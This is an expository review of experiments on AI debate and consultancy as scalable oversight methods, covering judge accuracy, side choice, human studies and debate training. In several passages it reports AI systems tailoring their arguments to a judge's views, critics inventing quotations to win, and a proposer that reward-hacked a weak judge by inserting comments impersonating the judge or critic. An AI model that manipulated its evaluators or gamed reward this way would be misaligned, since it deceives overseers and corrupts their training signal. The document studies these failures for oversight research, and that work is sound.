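Kenton and colleagues built the open versions from sessions they had already run. They took Gemini 1.5 Pro's direct answer to each question, and on extractive tasks Gemini could see the article when it answered. Gemini had already defended both answers to every question in the assigned consultancies, so they kept the session in which it defended its direct answer and left out the other. They kept all the debates, because one of the two debaters always defended that answer, and labelled that debater the protagonist.

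In one TruthfulQA session that this filter could remove, the question was how long ago an AI first beat a professional at the board game Go, and the consultant had to defend 1996. The judge asked for the names of the program and the player. The consultant offered a program called Handtalk, never named an opponent, and said records from the period were hard to find. The judge chose 2016, the answer marked correct. If Gemini's direct answer was also 2016, the open results exclude this session and keep the one in which the consultant defended 2016.

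The filter takes little extra work, and it lets the researchers compare the assigned and open versions using the same arguments. But the advocates and judges still had prompts written for the assigned version. The consultant's prompt described its answer as assigned, told it not to concede and put winning ahead of "absolute honesty". The judge's prompt said that the consultant might be defending either the correct or the incorrect answer, and didn't mention that the consultant was now usually right. A judge who knew this would probably have trusted the consultant more.

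Gemini also gave its direct answers without having to persuade anyone, so the experiment can't show whether a consultant trying to win would choose the answer it believes or one that is easier to defend. Roger's argument depends on which it would choose.

### Right choices and wrong choices

The table shows how often Gemini's direct answer was right. The counts of wrong choices follow from the percentages and the number of questions.

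| Type of task | Right choices | Wrong choices | Points needed on wrong choices per point lost on right ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 88% | about 46 of 384 | 7.3 |
| Closed | 84% | about 102 of 640 | 5.3 |
| Multimodal | 71% | about 37 of 128 | 2.4 |

In open consultancy, judges mostly followed the consultant, and Kenton and colleagues report that it convinced them about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, judges rejected far more of the wrong choices, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

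The last column of the table shows why this trade may not raise overall accuracy. If *p* is the share of right choices, a method that loses one point of accuracy on right choices has to gain *p*/(1 − *p*) points on wrong ones to keep overall accuracy the same. On extractive tasks, where wrong choices were rarest, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On closed and multimodal tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both, but the weaker judges were less accurate with debate on closed tasks.

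Debate beat consultancy on every task when sides were assigned but lost that lead when models chose their sides, even though the transcripts came from the same sessions. The filter left the debates as they were, so their overall accuracy stayed the same. But it raised the share of consultants defending the right answer from 50% to between 71% and 88%, which helps any judge who tends to agree with the consultant.

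High accuracy of this kind is little evidence of the judge's skill, because a judge who always agreed with the model would be as accurate as the model's direct answers. To exceed that accuracy, the judge has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges in open debate were better at this.

Kenton and colleagues care most about the wrong choices because they see these methods as ways to train models. If a judge rewards wrong answers as often as right ones, training may reinforce the model's mistakes. This is a good reason to prefer open debate, but the evidence is indirect because the right and wrong choices concern different questions. A judge could find a wrong answer to a hard question as convincing as a right answer to an easy one, yet still prefer the right answer to each question over the wrong one. Training would then push the model towards the truth. Comparing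 the two assigned consultancies on each question that Gemini got wrong would test whether judges do this.

### Why wrong choices are hard to catch

When the consultant defended the right answer, judges were about equally accurate in open and assigned consultancy. They caught fewer wrong answers in open consultancy, probably because models choose wrong answers mainly on harder questions.

An example with invented numbers shows why only one of the two figures changes much. Suppose the consultant gets 84 easy questions right and 16 hard ones wrong.

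| Judge's accuracy | On the easy questions | On the hard questions | Assigned consultancy | Open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant defends the right answer | 85% | 60% | 81% | 85% |
| Consultant defends the wrong answer | 70% | 30% | 64% | 30% |

The model chooses the right answer on most of the questions, so the judge's accuracy on those stays close to the assigned average. All of the model's wrong choices come from the 16 hard questions. Assigned consultancy hides the judge's weakness on these wrong choices because the judge also gets credit for rejecting wrong answers to easy questions, which the model would never have chosen.

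The judge may also share the consultant's mistakes. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judges its own arguments on a closed task, the judge and the consultant are the same model with the same information. If the consultant's direct answer was wrong, the judge would probably have given the same answer alone, and the consultant's argument only supports it. In a debate, the judge at least sees an argument for the other answer.

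### Choosing a side with the judge in mind

Carro and colleagues asked models to choose sides in their 2025 study of moral dilemmas and other contested questions. Before each consultancy and each turn-based debate, a model read a description of the judge and picked the side it preferred to defend. The researchers wrote each description to clash with the model's own view. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might face a judge described as vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. In the debates, the other model then got the opposing side, as in open debate.

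The four models often abandoned their earlier view for the one that seemed to suit the judge, but rarely when the researchers didn't describe the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where nobody would contradict them, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

A model's direct answer may therefore not predict which side it would choose when trying to win. But the questions had no answer key, so a model that switched sides was not defending a known falsehood. A model might be less willing to argue against a known fact than against its own moral opinion.

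The judge also favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models, by more than chance could explain. Kenton and colleagues had found no significant difference in judge accuracy between debates with alternating and simultaneous turns. But an open debate that always let the same side speak last could still give that side an unearned advantage.

### When people know the model is usually right

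The model judges in the Kenton experiment did not know how often the consultant was right, but the people Recchia and colleagues studied knew that their model was right most of the time, but not always. In the first of two studies, 192 online participants each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers had tested the model on every question beforehand and arranged the sets so that it was right on exactly three of the four.

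Participants first gave their own answer and a probability. They then talked freely with GPT-3.5 and answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question. They could press a button to put the original question to the model, and the instructions suggested ways to cross-examine it, such as asking about each option in a fresh conversation. Half of the participants also read two model-written arguments, one for each answer, before the conversation. This setup resembles double consultancy because neither argument replied to the other.

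| | Accuracy | Compared with the model's 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Participants before the conversation | 55% | |
| After the conversation, all participants | 71% | lower (p = 0.007) |
| After the conversation alone | 69% | lower (p = 0.003) |
| After both arguments and the conversation | 73% | no significant difference (p = 0.37) |

The conversation helped people, but they would have scored higher by accepting the model's original answer every time. On average, they raised their probability for that answer from 53% to 81%. They raised it less when the answer was wrong, so they noticed some of the model's errors. Telling half of them about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

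In the study, the model's original answer was wrong in 192 of the 768 cases, and participants still answered 72 of those (37.5%) correctly. To reach 71% accuracy overall, they must have answered correctly in about 82% of the cases where the model was right. Because the model was right 75% of the time, they would have had to correct 54% of its wrong answers to make up for the roughly 18% of its right answers that they got wrong.

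Only some of the 72 successes came from good investigation by the participants. In 40, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one earlier. The other 12 included slips, a participant who already knew the answer, and cases in which the conversation had produced nothing useful.

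Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy. It did help when the model's original answer was wrong (p < 0.001), and it made participants move less towards the model's answer overall. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that hearing the other side helps a judge most when the model has chosen badly. The human evidence is weaker, because the comparison was exploratory and the arguments came without rebuttals. Participants who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall, with an average Brier score (the squared error of a probability, where lower is better) of 0.376 against 0.329 for the others.

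The second study gave people long answers written by GPT-4 and let them check the claims online. One group also got research guidance from GPT-4, which did not help overall. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even when they were wrong.

Bowman and colleagues used a similar setup in 2022, but nobody told the assistant which answer to defend. Their participants did beat the model. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on MMLU questions, people were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one message with the assistant. They suggest that many participants simply answered what they knew and accepted the assistant's answer to everything else. This strategy can make the person and model together more accurate than either alone, even if the person never spots a bad argument. It stops helping once the model knows everything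 the person knows.

### Debates only where two models disagree

Open debate still makes one debater argue for an answer it might not have chosen. Kenton and colleagues suggest a version in which both debaters choose freely and may pick the same answer. Researchers have since run experiments on cases where two models choose differently. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also lets both debaters argue for their own positions, but they debate an answer that a model has written.

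In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), four small vision-language models answered questions about images from three datasets. Each pair debated only the questions on which they disagreed. The judge, a larger language model that could not see the image, read a description from each debater and two rounds of argument. The researchers also ran consultancies on the same questions, with each model defending its own answer.

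The answers still came from a list. One dataset has yes-or-no questions, and the researchers used only the questions with listed options from the other two. But nobody had to choose a distractor or assign a side, because the models' own answers narrowed a longer list to two. The judge could reject both answers on multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Accuracy of its own answers | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
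|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

These figures cover only questions on which the model disagreed with another model. Judges did better with debate in every row, by less than a point for the strongest model and by almost 13 points for the weakest. Three of the four consultants convinced the judge much more often than they were right. In debates, win rates stayed much closer to accuracy. This matches the pattern Kenton and colleagues found, and here the models defended answers they had actually given.

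Models did not always argue well for the answers they believed. In one debate about a map of hospital beds, a debater first described Georgia as darker than New Jersey, then New Jersey as darker than Georgia. Its opponent switched from New Jersey to Georgia.

Adhikari and Lapata also trained models on reasoning drawn from the judge's verdicts, without using the answer key, and tested them on a dataset left out of training. Training on debate verdicts raised average accuracy from 45.3% to 52.1% for an older LLaVA model and from 63.2% to 67.5% for LLaVA-OneVision. Training on consultancy verdicts lowered the older model's accuracy to 43.4% and raised the newer one's only to 65.0%. The debate verdicts were therefore useful for training even though many were wrong.

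Jiang and colleagues also kept the listed options, and used questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. Their alternative to debate is called disagreement resolution. In each round, both models look for the premise or step they disagree on, then each keeps its own answer or adopts the other's. The models stop when they agree or after five rounds.

| Average accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
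|---|---|---|
| Judge after debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Judge after separate arguments without replies | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| Stronger model's original answers | 64.4% | 64.9% |

The judge had little to do in disagreement resolution. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The score therefore mostly measures how often the two models agreed on the correct answer. GPT-4o and Claude often agreed on the wrong one, so their result was worse than Claude's original answers. For this pair, whether disagreement resolution beat debate depended on the judge's strength. It scored 6.3 points higher than debate with the weakest of three judges and about three points lower with the other two.

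A rule that starts a debate only when two models disagree can't catch mistakes that both make. In Captain Orrin's story, both models might overlook the line about the fuel gauge and answer that the ship was short of fuel. Neither model would then argue for the disease, and the judge would never hear about the gauge. Open debate avoids this by always assigning one debater the opposing answer, though that debater may then have to argue against the answer it would have chosen. The opposing answer can be assigned automatically because the question has only two listed answers.

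## Debates over answers that the model writes itself

In the experiments described so far, the judge or the advocates started from a list of possible answers. In several studies from 2026, a model instead gets an open question, such as a programming task, and writes the answer itself. The researchers can still score the judge because they choose tasks with an automatic check, such as a set of tests that a correct program must pass.

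### What the judge has to decide

In a dual-proposer debate, two models each write an answer and defend it. The judge rules on each answer separately and may accept both or reject both. In a proposer-critic debate, only the proposer writes an answer. The critic agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. Open debate over listed options also lets the first debater choose an answer, but the second debater must oppose that choice.

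If the ship's owners had ordered Captain Orrin home, a proposer could say so even though neither listed answer did. But two proposers could both miss the correct answer. Refuting one proposer's answer would not prove the other's, because nobody has told the judge that one of them must be right.

How often both answers are wrong depends on how much the two models' mistakes overlap. The table assumes that each model solves 60% of the problems.

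| | Both right | Exactly one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models make mistakes independently | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| Models always give the same answer | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Experimenters list one right and one wrong answer | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Two copies of one model are likely to be closer to the second row than the first. In one experiment described below, both copies of GPT-5-mini solved the programming task in 82% of rounds. The study's figures suggest that each copy alone was right about 84% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would have been right in only 71% of rounds. With the observed overlap, exactly one copy would be right in about 4% of rounds and both would be wrong in about 14%. Debates between a right and a wrong answer, the only kind that a fixed pair produces, would therefore be the rarest.

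Both models can also be wrong in a proposer-critic debate, if the critic accepts a wrong answer. If the proposer is wrong 40% of the time and the critic misses a quarter of those mistakes, the judge hears two models agree on a wrong answer in 10% of debates.

The word "free-form" can describe either the answers or the debate. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) apply it to the debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. This does not by itself mean that the models wrote the answers, because advocates can argue in whatever form they like about two listed answers.

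### When both debaters were wrong

Elasky and Nakasako tested both formats in *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (February 2026). The weaker GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini's arguments, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B's. The tasks came from BigCodeBench+, a set of programming problems with tests, and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. After writing their answers, the two advocates gave two rounds of simultaneous speeches.

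The researchers compared each debate with a consultancy that had the same number of proposers. In a dual consultancy, each of two models defended its own answer without replying to the other. In a third condition, the judge saw only the answers.

Across 16 combinations of dataset, model family, number of proposers and method of choosing speeches, judges were less accurate with debate than with consultancy in 11, about equally accurate in four and more accurate in one. Dual-proposer debate made judges significantly less accurate in six of eight comparisons and made no difference in the other two.

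Judges who saw only the answers did at least as well as those who also read speeches in nearly every condition. Seeing a strong model's answer helped the weak judge, but reading speeches about it had no measurable further benefit.

The main problem was that judges accepted wrong answers. With two GPT-5-mini proposers on the programming tasks, the judge endorsed 30% of wrong solutions when it saw only the answers, 39% after a dual consultancy and 90% after a debate. When both proposers were wrong, the judge gave the right verdict 62% of the time after a consultancy and 11% after a debate.

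Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. That inference is valid with a fixed pair of answers, but here it led the judge to accept a mistake. This may not be the whole explanation, because preliminary data suggested that judges leaned towards calling both answers correct, and a judge who reasoned by elimination would accept only one.

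The speeches in dual consultancy changed 4.6% of the verdicts that the judge reached from the answers alone, and those in dual debate changed 21%. About three-quarters of the changes after a debate made the verdict worse, which is roughly 16 of every 100 verdicts in debate.

Debate looked more promising when the advocates could select their speeches. In half of the conditions, the model wrote four versions of each speech and used the highest-scoring one, without changing its answer. In proposer-critic debates on ARC-AGI with the GPT-5 models, this raised judge accuracy from 72.6% to 80.1%, while accuracy in the matching consultancies fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. Debate beat consultancy only in this condition. On the programming tasks with a single proposer, selection helped consultancy slightly more than debate, but GPT-5-mini already solved most of those tasks, so debate could improve little.

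Self-written answers also make errors in the answer key harder to spot, because the key is a set of tests rather than one marked option. The researchers found broken tests in 171 of the original BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks and ambiguous instructions in 208. Cleaning the dataset raised the judges' measured accuracy by 20 to 25 percentage points. The debates had helped expose these problems, because disagreements between models often came from an ambiguity in the task.

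### A stronger critic

In May 2026, Elasky and Nakasako published a second study with Naman Goyal, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, with a more positive result. It used only proposer-critic debate. The critic stated whether it agreed with the proposer's answer before the speeches began, and neither side could change its position afterwards. The baseline was open consultancy, which used the same answer but had no critic.

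The programming tasks were 976 competition problems from CodeContests+. The logic tasks were the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. The researchers tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge from the same developer. The difference in ability was large on the puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% alone and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. The difference was only 9 to 13 points on the programming problems.

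The researchers stopped using judge accuracy as their main measure. The proposers were right more than half the time, so accuracy would have rewarded the blind agreement that consultancy encouraged. They used macro-F1 instead, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. For each class of answer,

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

For right answers, precision *P* is the share of the judge's accepted answers that were right, and recall *R* is the share of right answers that the judge accepted. For wrong answers, both are calculated from the judge's rejections. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores.

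Suppose a proposer is right 60.8% of the time and a judge accepts every answer. The judge's accuracy is then 60.8%. For right answers, precision is 0.608 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.756. The judge never identifies a wrong answer, so F1 for wrong answers is zero, and the average of the two F1 scores is 0.378.

By this measure, debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (p < 0.001), by 15.7 with Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (p = 0.003) and by 14.0 with the larger pair of Qwen models (p < 0.001). With OpenAI's gpt-oss models and a smaller pair of Qwen models, the differences were 1.4 and −0.2 points, and neither was significant. The experiment could have missed gains of up to about three to five points in those two pairings.

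Part of the gain for the larger Qwen models came from the wording of the judge's prompt. The original prompt required the judge to work through an example and treat the proposer's defence as biased. When the researchers removed these and two other instructions, consultancy improved by 8.2 points and debate by 1.4, so debate's lead shrank to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the better estimate. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt, so the two largest claims about logic depend on one prompt each. Those claims also depend on only about 120 puzzles.

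In June, the researchers added competition mathematics and rewrote their post *When does debate help a weak judge*. The table gives macro-F1 for all eight combinations. In the "Answer and critique" column, the judge read the critic's opening statement but no later speeches.

| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
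| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
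| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The researchers count five gains over consultancy, including one for gpt-oss in mathematics. But consultancy is a poor baseline in mathematics because all three judges did worse with it than when they saw only the answer. For gpt-oss, debate only avoided that drop. Debate clearly beats seeing the answer alone in four of the eight rows, and in those rows the February finding that speeches add nothing no longer holds.

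### When the critic helps

According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge must then check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

Both conditions held in the three of the original five pairings where debate helped, and neither held in the other two. In those two, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at classifying answers, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better than its judge. Being better at checking answers than at producing them was not enough for debate to help, since this was true of the debaters in all five pairings.

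To see whether judges checked the claims, the researchers reviewed transcripts in which the verdict was correct. In the three successful pairings, judges checked the claims themselves in 91% to 100% of full debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smaller Qwen judge did so in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. With a critic present, these two judges more often reported what each side had said without testing it.

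An experiment with a stronger judge supports the first condition. When the researchers replaced the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model that was already playing proposer and critic, macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 after consultancy, but only from 0.833 to 0.837 after debate. Debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the new judge could already find most of the mistakes the critic had been pointing out.

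The evidence for the second condition is weaker. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Judges in the successful pairings also scored within three points of their critic's own macro-F1, the score they would have got by copying the critic. The researchers acknowledge in their June post that much of the judges' behaviour is probably "just rubber stamping". The judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop occurs because the questions critics get wrong are harder, but a judge who really checked each claim should have caught more of the critic's mistakes.

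Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. Compared with consultancy, debate lowered the false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points in the three successful pairings, while the share of right answers rejected stayed about the same. The critic gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input that would make the program fail.

Opus 4.5 had a different weakness. When it saw only an answer, it often rejected correct solutions to puzzles it could not solve itself. Adding the critic's opening statement made it 33.3 points more likely to accept a correct answer and 8.5 points more likely to accept a wrong one.

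Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairings, judges who read the full debate and judges who read only the answer and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. A second consultant, which gave and defended another answer but did not check the first, was no substitute for the critic. On the programming problems, adding one made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the smaller pair (p = 0.003).

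### What changed between the two studies

The February study found that debate usually worsened the judge's performance, but the May study found that it often helped. Between the two studies, the researchers dropped dual-proposer debate because a model judged only on its own answer has little reason to examine the other one. They also switched to datasets with better answer keys and more room for improvement, used stronger models, and replaced accuracy with macro-F1.

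The new measure does not explain the reversal, because ordinary accuracy also rose in the three successful pairings, by 10.8 points for Gemini, 10.9 for Opus and 7.6 for Qwen. Dropping the dual-proposer format explains some of it, since judges had most often accepted two wrong answers in that format. But debate had also lost most of the single-proposer comparisons in February, so the format cannot be the only reason.

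Stronger models are another plausible reason. The results for the two pairings that did not benefit in May resemble those from February, and the smaller Qwen pair used the same judge, Qwen3-4B. But no experiment changed the models while keeping the tasks and format the same, so the size of each effect is unknown.

### A grader or an adversary?

In a comment on *When does debate help a weak judge*, Michael objected that a critic who may agree is not really debating. A critic who honestly reports a view doesn't provide the adversarial test that Michael considers essential. Michael said the method sounded like "a scaffolded grader", a model that grades an answer with help from another model's assessment.

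Elasky and Nakasako agreed that their debate was not adversarial. They had not forced the critic to disagree because they wanted a fair comparison with open consultancy. For training, they proposed rewarding one side and penalizing the other when the two disagreed. When the two sides agreed, both would be penalized if they were wrong and would otherwise receive nothing. Without an answer key, however, the judge would have to discover that both were wrong, and the February study suggests that judges are bad at this.

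Michael also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate automatically. When half of the answers are right, a judge who accepts half of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who accepts 90% at random has about 0.40. (Michael's comment gives 0.18 for the second judge, which is close to the F1 for wrong answers alone.) If consultancy merely makes a judge agree more often, its macro-F1 can fall even if the judge is no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

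The researchers tested whether the judge's tendency to agree explains the 14-point gap between debate and consultancy. They used the larger Qwen pair on the programming problems, where the proposer was right 73.7% of the time. The judge accepted 79.0% of answers after a debate and 86.4% after a consultancy. A judge that accepted answers at random at those rates would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, a difference of about one point, so the tendency to agree explains very little of the gap.

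They also recalculated the results with Youden's *J*, a measure from diagnostic testing:

*J* = *a* + *b* − 1.

As in the earlier formulas, *a* is the chance that the judge accepts a right answer and *b* is the chance that the judge rejects a wrong one. A judge who guesses scores zero on *J*, no matter how often they accept answers. For a judge who only accepts or rejects, *J* is half the squared-error version of the agent score difference. Unlike that score, *J* can be calculated from right answers to some questions and wrong answers to others, so it works when the model writes only one answer to each question. Debate was significantly better than consultancy in all five cases the researchers had counted as gains.

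This reply answers the statistical objection better than it answers the objection about adversaries. Another commenter pointed out that each judge came from the same model family as its critic, so the two might share blind spots. The researchers thought this likely and planned to test pairs from different families.

### Choosing answers that survive criticism

Most debate experiments measure whether the judge gives the right verdict. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, examines whether selecting answers that win debates gives the user more correct answers. If it does, training a proposer to win debates might do the same.

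Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. In a longer version, it also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique, which brought the total to about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated the probability that each solution was right. If *J*(*s*, *c*) is that probability after the judge has read solution *s* and critique *c*, the ideal selection is the solution that maximises

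min over *c* of *J*(*s*, *c*).

The proposer looks for the solution that does best against its most damaging critique. Suppose a wrong program gets 90% from the judge when nobody criticises it and 40% after its most damaging critique, while a correct one gets 80% and 70%. The proposer would pick the wrong program if it went by the judge's first impression, but it picks the correct one when it compares the scores after criticism. The experiments used a less extreme version of this selection, calculating what would happen if the proposer chose from up to 20 solutions and the critic from ten critiques.

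The main experiments covered 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F-Lean (mathematical proofs that a computer can check). Arcadia chose questions that Sonnet solved less than 60% of the time.

On LiveCodeBench, when solutions were selected by the judge's opinion alone, a proposer with more solutions to choose from convinced the judge more often but was right less often. Adding a critic reversed this fall in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the grid puzzles, selection without a critic already raised accuracy by about 20 points, and the critic and rebuttal each raised it further. On the mathematical proofs, the critic also helped, but the rebuttal lowered accuracy.

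Some of these gains might have come simply from generating more text. To test this, Arcadia ran the proposer without a critic and gave it a thinking budget equal to the longest debate transcript. Debate still did better on the programming and grid tasks, but extra thinking did better on the proofs.

Choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made no detectable difference. Arcadia treats this as inconclusive because selecting from a limited number of critiques makes the estimates noisy. The questions may also have been too easy, or the proposer too weakly optimised, for a stronger critic to matter. The debaters had no private reasoning, so critics often raised several false objections before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them.

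### Training the proposer against a critic

Selecting from a fixed set of answers cannot show what a model would learn over thousands of training steps. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses an AI judge's verdicts as the reward. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

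In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of eight judge verdicts that accepted the solution. This closely resembles the open consultancy that Roger proposed in 2024, with the fixed pair of answers removed. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic. The critic's reward was 1 − *r*, where *r* was the proposer's reward, so the critic gained whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one.

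| Training method | Highest accuracy of the model's own answers |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key as the reward | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdict alone and training on the answer key. It made a larger difference later in training, when accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic but fell without one. The reward kept rising as accuracy fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. The proposer trained without a critic learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or critic, and almost all of its solutions contained them by the time training was 60% complete. Stable accuracy matters most where no answer key exists, because developers there could not otherwise tell when to stop training.

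The baseline result is a problem for Roger's argument that rewarding convincing answers leads to true ones. Rewarding them did lead to true answers at first, even when a prompt told the proposer to give wrong ones. Training overrode that instruction, and the model reached a peak accuracy similar to that of a model with the normal prompt. But continued training against one weak judge taught the proposer to convince the judge without a correct answer. Khan's claim that getting true answers may require an opponent fits this experiment better.

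The experiment also addresses part of Michael's objection, because its critic was an adversary. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training the critic often conceded. Later it rarely did, whichever prompt it had, because it was rewarded only for rejection. In preliminary tests, versions that allowed draws or used a fixed critic did no better than the baseline. These results need not conflict with Arcadia's finding that a better critic made no difference, because Arcadia's proposer only selected from existing solutions and could not learn to beat a fixed critic over a long training run.

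An adversarial critic can also exploit the judge. Before the researchers limited the length of critiques, the critic won almost every debate by writing long ones, which the judge tended to favour. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which the proposer also became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms.

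Whether a rebuttal helped depended on the judge. Letting the proposer reply did not help the normal judge. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic began inventing quotations and the judge often believed them. With this judge, a rebuttal improved both the verdicts and the proposer's accuracy. This may explain why rebuttals usually helped in Arcadia's experiments, where the judge also gave its estimate without reasoning first, but not in those of Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal.

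In a further test, the researchers used the answer key to train the critic on fixed solutions. The critic learned to classify them accurately but had more trouble convincing this judge that an answer was wrong, and it improved only slowly when its reward depended on the judge reaching the correct verdict.

The judge's task is harder here because there is no list of candidate answers. The judge had to decide whether the proposer's final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. A solution with a faulty step can still reach the right number, so a critic who exposes the fault has not proved the answer wrong, and the judge may have to solve the problem to find out. With two listed answers, the judge could at least check whether correcting the step led to the other one.

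## What has to replace the answer key in free-form questions

Most science questions have no automatic check like the ones in the 2026 programming and puzzle experiments. An experimenter who removes the answer options from a science question must find another way to compare answers, record the judge's verdict, handle partly right answers and decide what is true.

### One question without its options

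The GPQA question about the lifetimes of two quantum states is a good test case. In a version with invented numbers, one state lasts 2 nanoseconds and the other 5. Which energy difference would let a physicist clearly tell them apart: 10⁻¹¹, 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁴ electronvolts (eV)?

The energy of a state that lasts for a time *τ* is spread over a width of about *ħ*/*τ*, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, 6.58 × 10⁻¹⁶ eV·s. The two widths are about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ eV, so the states can be told apart only if their energies differ by well over the sum, 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ eV. Only 10⁻⁴ eV is large enough, so it is the correct option in the answer key.

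Without the options, the question becomes "What energy difference would let a physicist clearly tell these states apart?" If Debater A writes "anything well above half a millionth of an electronvolt" and Debater B writes "10⁻³ eV", both are right, but neither gives the key's answer of 10⁻⁴ eV. A grader who insisted on the key's value would mark both answers wrong and also mark down a judge who accepted them.

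The options had made the question specific by showing that any large enough value would be correct. Many multiple-choice questions depend on their options in this way. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found this when they removed the options from two datasets for *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. Of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, they kept the 126 that two annotators both considered specific enough and thought had a single right answer.

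Answer options can also reveal which answer is right. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It was right 83% of the time on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, and 34% of the time on SuperGPQA, where guessing gives 10%. A judge in a two-option experiment could therefore beat a coin flip by noticing how right answers tend to be worded, a shortcut that free-form questions remove.

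### When two answers are the same

An experimenter needs a way to test whether two answers are equivalent, both to compare an answer with a reference and to tell whether two debaters disagree at all. For example, an energy difference of 0.46 millionths of an electronvolt is the same as 7.4 × 10⁻²⁶ joules, and a spectroscopist might give it as a frequency of about 110 megahertz.

Programs that compare written formulas can fail to recognize that two formulas are equal. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, describe a question about the tension in a rope around three balls of weight *P*. The model answered *P*/(3√6), which equals the reference answer, √6*P*/18, but the benchmark's grading program gave it no credit.

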